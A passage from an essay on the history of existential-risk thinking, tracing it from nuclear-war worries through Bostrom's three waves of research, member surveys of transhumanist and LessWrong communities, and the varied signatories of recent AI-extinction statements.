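Existential risk was an influential idea long before Bostrom defined it. According to *The Precipice*, people discussed it under the heading of nuclear war, and the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces how the manifesto led to the first Pugwash Conference in 1957. At these conferences, scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. Veterans of the American bomb project had already founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which introduced the Doomsday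 Clock in 1947. The clock still shows how close the *Bulletin*'s board thinks the world is to destruction.

Russell was not a transhumanist. In 1924 he published *Icarus* in reply to Haldane's *Daedalus*, predicting that powerful groups would use science to increase their own power rather than to make people happy. But the two traditions overlapped somewhat. Another signatory of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto was Hermann Muller, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering that radiation causes mutations. In *Out of the Night* (1935), Muller proposed improving the human species by artificially inseminating women with the sperm of exceptional men.

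In the early 1980s, some scientists began to worry that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could be more dangerous than radiation. The smoke would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight long enough to ruin harvests around the world, an effect called nuclear winter. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues modelled it in a 1983 paper in *Science*. Scientists still dispute how severe it would be. Sagan wrote about it for a popular magazine before the paper came out, because he wanted to influence politicians and the public. Beard and Torres quote the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as telling Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation.

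Sagan calculated how many future lives extinction would prevent, twenty years before Bostrom did. He assumed that the population would stay at about five billion, that people would live for about a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he considered typical of a successful species. That gives 100,000 generations of five billion, or 500 trillion people. Even without space colonies, uploads or posthumans, this estimate makes extinction a million times worse than a war that kills 500 million. Thorstad's objection still applies, because Sagan's estimate assumes that people who avoid nuclear war will survive everything else for ten million years.

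The most thorough early study was *The End of the World* (1996), in which the Canadian philosopher John Leslie defended the Doomsday Argument. The extropians were still debating it two years later. The argument has you treat yourself as a random one of all the people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two if the total will be 200 billion, but only one in 1,000 if it will be 100 trillion. If you started out thinking those totals equally likely, you should now favour the smaller by 500 to 1. Critics doubt that anyone can treat themselves as a random draw from people who may never exist, and Beard and Torres report that most outsiders to the field are sceptical. But the argument requires no view about enhancement, and transhumanists took it from an academic philosopher.

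Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Beard and Torres think the number has little scientific value, though it drew attention to the subject. Rees later helped found the Cambridge centre with Tallinn. He told a group of cryonics enthusiasts in California who interviewed him that he would rather end up in an English churchyard than in a Californian refrigerator. Yet he thinks posthumans may one day explore space, so he objects more to the transhumanists' personal hopes than to their picture of the far future.

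Günther Anders, an early writer on extinction, attacked the wish to be more than human. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, argues that researchers wrongly believe they were almost the first to think about these questions, and points to the post-war philosophers Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Anders. Anders spent much of his life writing and campaigning against nuclear weapons. He also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel because they were born rather than manufactured, and so seem inferior to their own machines. He thought people who tried to re-engineer themselves to match their machines were suffering from it.

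Bostrom therefore did not invent the fear of extinction, but he brought the separate dangers together under one concept.

### Three waves of existential-risk studies

Beard and Torres divide the academic field that followed into three waves. The first began with Bostrom's 2002 paper and took its values from transhumanism and total utilitarianism. The second grew out of effective altruism after 2009. Its members had no prior commitment to transhumanism, but most wanted to create as much value as possible, and they brought expert surveys, subjective probabilities and a lot of money. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition that fits this aim, under which an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. Someone who sees no value in posthuman life can use this definition unchanged.

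The third wave came from researchers in disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They have no common theory of what would make the future good, and they focus more on the dangers humanity faces now than on how it might flourish. They also reject sorting risks by one main cause, such as an asteroid or a virus, because a trigger alone is usually not enough to cause a disaster.

For example, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas distinguish a hazard from people's exposure and vulnerability to it. When a supervolcano erupts, the eruption is the hazard. Everyone is exposed to it because it dims the sunlight, and they are vulnerable if their food system cannot survive several bad harvests. A government that considers vulnerability as well as hazards will store food in addition to studying volcanoes, and the stored food would also help after an asteroid impact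 or a nuclear war.

Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and population campaigner, disagrees most with Bostrom. She complains that researchers prefer "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to one discipline, and neglect slow ones such as soil erosion and the loss of fresh water. Like Torres, she thinks extinction would be bad because of the harm to "living, breathing human beings", not because of the lives that would never begin.

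Kuhlemann shows that one can study existential risk while rejecting both transhumanism and total utilitarianism. But as Parfit's comparison implies, on her view extinction is only slightly worse than many disasters that people would survive. She accepts this and wants researchers to study a wider range of catastrophes. Anyone who wants to keep existential risk as a separate subject needs to give weight to future people, human culture or the past.

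Beard and Torres both belong to the third wave, so they are not neutral historians of it. They credit Torres with one of its concepts, "agential risk", the danger from people who would destroy the world if they could. They also concede that many researchers moved between the waves, and that when they were writing, around 2020, effective altruists with longtermist views may have been a majority of the field. The third wave is therefore evidence that existential-risk research can be done without transhumanism, but not that most of it is.

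### What members say about themselves

The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2004 and 2005 and received more than 1,100 replies. Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue*, lists the ten questions on which they agreed most. In 2005, 95 per cent said that people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities, and 80 per cent thought it would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer. None of the ten questions concerned extinction. On the closest one, 94 per cent agreed that people have a better chance of turning new technology to their advantage if they are open to it than if they try to ban it. Because Hughes listed only the questions with the most agreement, members may have cared about catastrophe but disagreed about it.

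When the association surveyed its members again in 2007, almost a third predicted that new technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, took this to mean these members were promoting technologies they expected to do terrible harm. That reading is possible, but someone who expected a sudden and wonderful singularity might also have agreed with the statement, since "cataclysmic" can mean violently disruptive as well as disastrous.

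Some transhumanists also doubted the movement's central idea about AI. In IEET's *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes reported that 58 per cent of the radical leftists in a survey supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 per cent of the other respondents.

For the rationalist community, the best evidence comes from LessWrong's surveys of its own readers. In 2009 a user called Yvain received 166 replies to a survey and reported them in *Survey results*. The median estimate was 20 per cent both for a catastrophe killing more than 90 per cent of people before 2100 and for anti-ageing drugs letting some people then alive reach the age of 1,000. So typical readers at that stage took the transhumanists' hopes about as seriously as the danger. Three respondents had signed up for cryonics, and another 99 were considering it.

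Signing up for cryonics is a useful measure because it takes money and paperwork, so it shows more than a passing interest. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 47 of 2,565 respondents (1.8 per cent) had signed up or were finishing the paperwork, the same share as in 2009. That share is small but far higher than in the general population, since only a few thousand people worldwide have made such arrangements. In the 2012 survey, about a sixth of long-standing members had signed up and no newcomers had, according to *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen. Yet the long-standing members thought cryonics less likely to work than the newcomers did. They may have been more willing to pay for a small chance of a very long life.

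A related group, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, was more sceptical. Yvain writes the blog under his usual pen name, Scott Alexander. The *ACX 2021 survey* put similar questions to roughly 2,550 readers, and 45 per cent had not signed up and did not intend to.

In a 2012 survey of nearly 1,200 LessWrong readers, 23 per cent named an engineered pandemic as the disaster most likely to kill over 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, ahead of environmental collapse (14.5 per cent) and unfriendly AI (13.5 per cent). Effective altruists have since ranked AI higher. A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that AI risk and biosecurity came top in the EA Survey among the more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations. Someone can prioritise AI or pandemics without any interest in radical life extension.

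None of these surveys measures the overlap directly. That would require asking the staff of organisations working on existential risk whether they call themselves transhumanists, and whether they would still do the work if they expected people to stay as they are. The samples are also self-selected, since LessWrong's most committed readers are the most likely to fill in a long questionnaire, and cryonics enthusiasts to answer questions about cryonics. The results show that transhumanist hopes were common among rationalists, especially early members, but not what share of the wider movement is transhumanist today.

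### Who joined later

The number of people working on AI safety has outgrown the old transhumanist network. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found 9,634 authors who had written on safety but not on ethics. By comparison, 760 people answered the transhumanist association's survey in 2007. Roytburg and Miller count work on reliability and security as safety, so many of these authors may never think about extinction. But it seems unlikely that most of them came to the subject through transhumanism.

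Public statements better show how varied the supporters have become. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern AI. So did Alan Robock, a climate scientist who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. McKibben is an especially clear example of a supporter who is not a transhumanist, because he had written a book against redesigning human beings, *Enough: Staying Human in an Engineered Age* (2003).

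The Future of Life Institute gathered a broader group of signatories for its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside Prince Harry, the former American national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. "Pacing the Frontier", another open letter, addressed the speed of AI development in July 2026.

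Bannon is openly hostile to transhumanism. Joe Allen, who has been the transhumanism editor of Bannon's programme, *War Room*, attacked the movement in *Dark Aeon* (2023). In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump, urging him not to let companies build autonomous machines that are smarter than people and beyond human control.

The Catholic Church takes a similar position. In 2008 its doctrinal office rejected genetic engineering for enhancement, partly because it would encourage a eugenic mentality. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican acknowledged the fear that AI weapons could threaten humanity's survival and called for serious attention to the danger.

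Religious belief can also give people reason to doubt the first premise. Moynihan, the historian interviewed by Hear This Idea, argues that for most of Western history people assumed that nothing could permanently destroy what is valuable, often because they thought God would not allow it. They saw an apocalypse as part of God's plan, not as the pointless accident that extinction would be. A believer who still expects God to prevent extinction has less reason to worry about it, but one who thinks God left people responsible for the world may feel obliged to act. Religion does not rule out transhumanism either. About a quarter of the transhumanists in Hughes's survey described themselves as religious or spiritual.

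We can't tell from a signature why someone signed. The chief executives of AI companies may want to look responsible, and Bannon may dislike the people who run those companies more than he fears the AI they build. But McKibben, Moore and the Vatican all had reasons to oppose superintelligence or fear AI without sharing any of Bostrom's hopes.

The October 2025 statement could attract both sides because it left open what should happen once its conditions were met. A transhumanist who hoped the ban would end could sign alongside a Franciscan who hoped it never would. Their disagreement would matter in practice only if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely.
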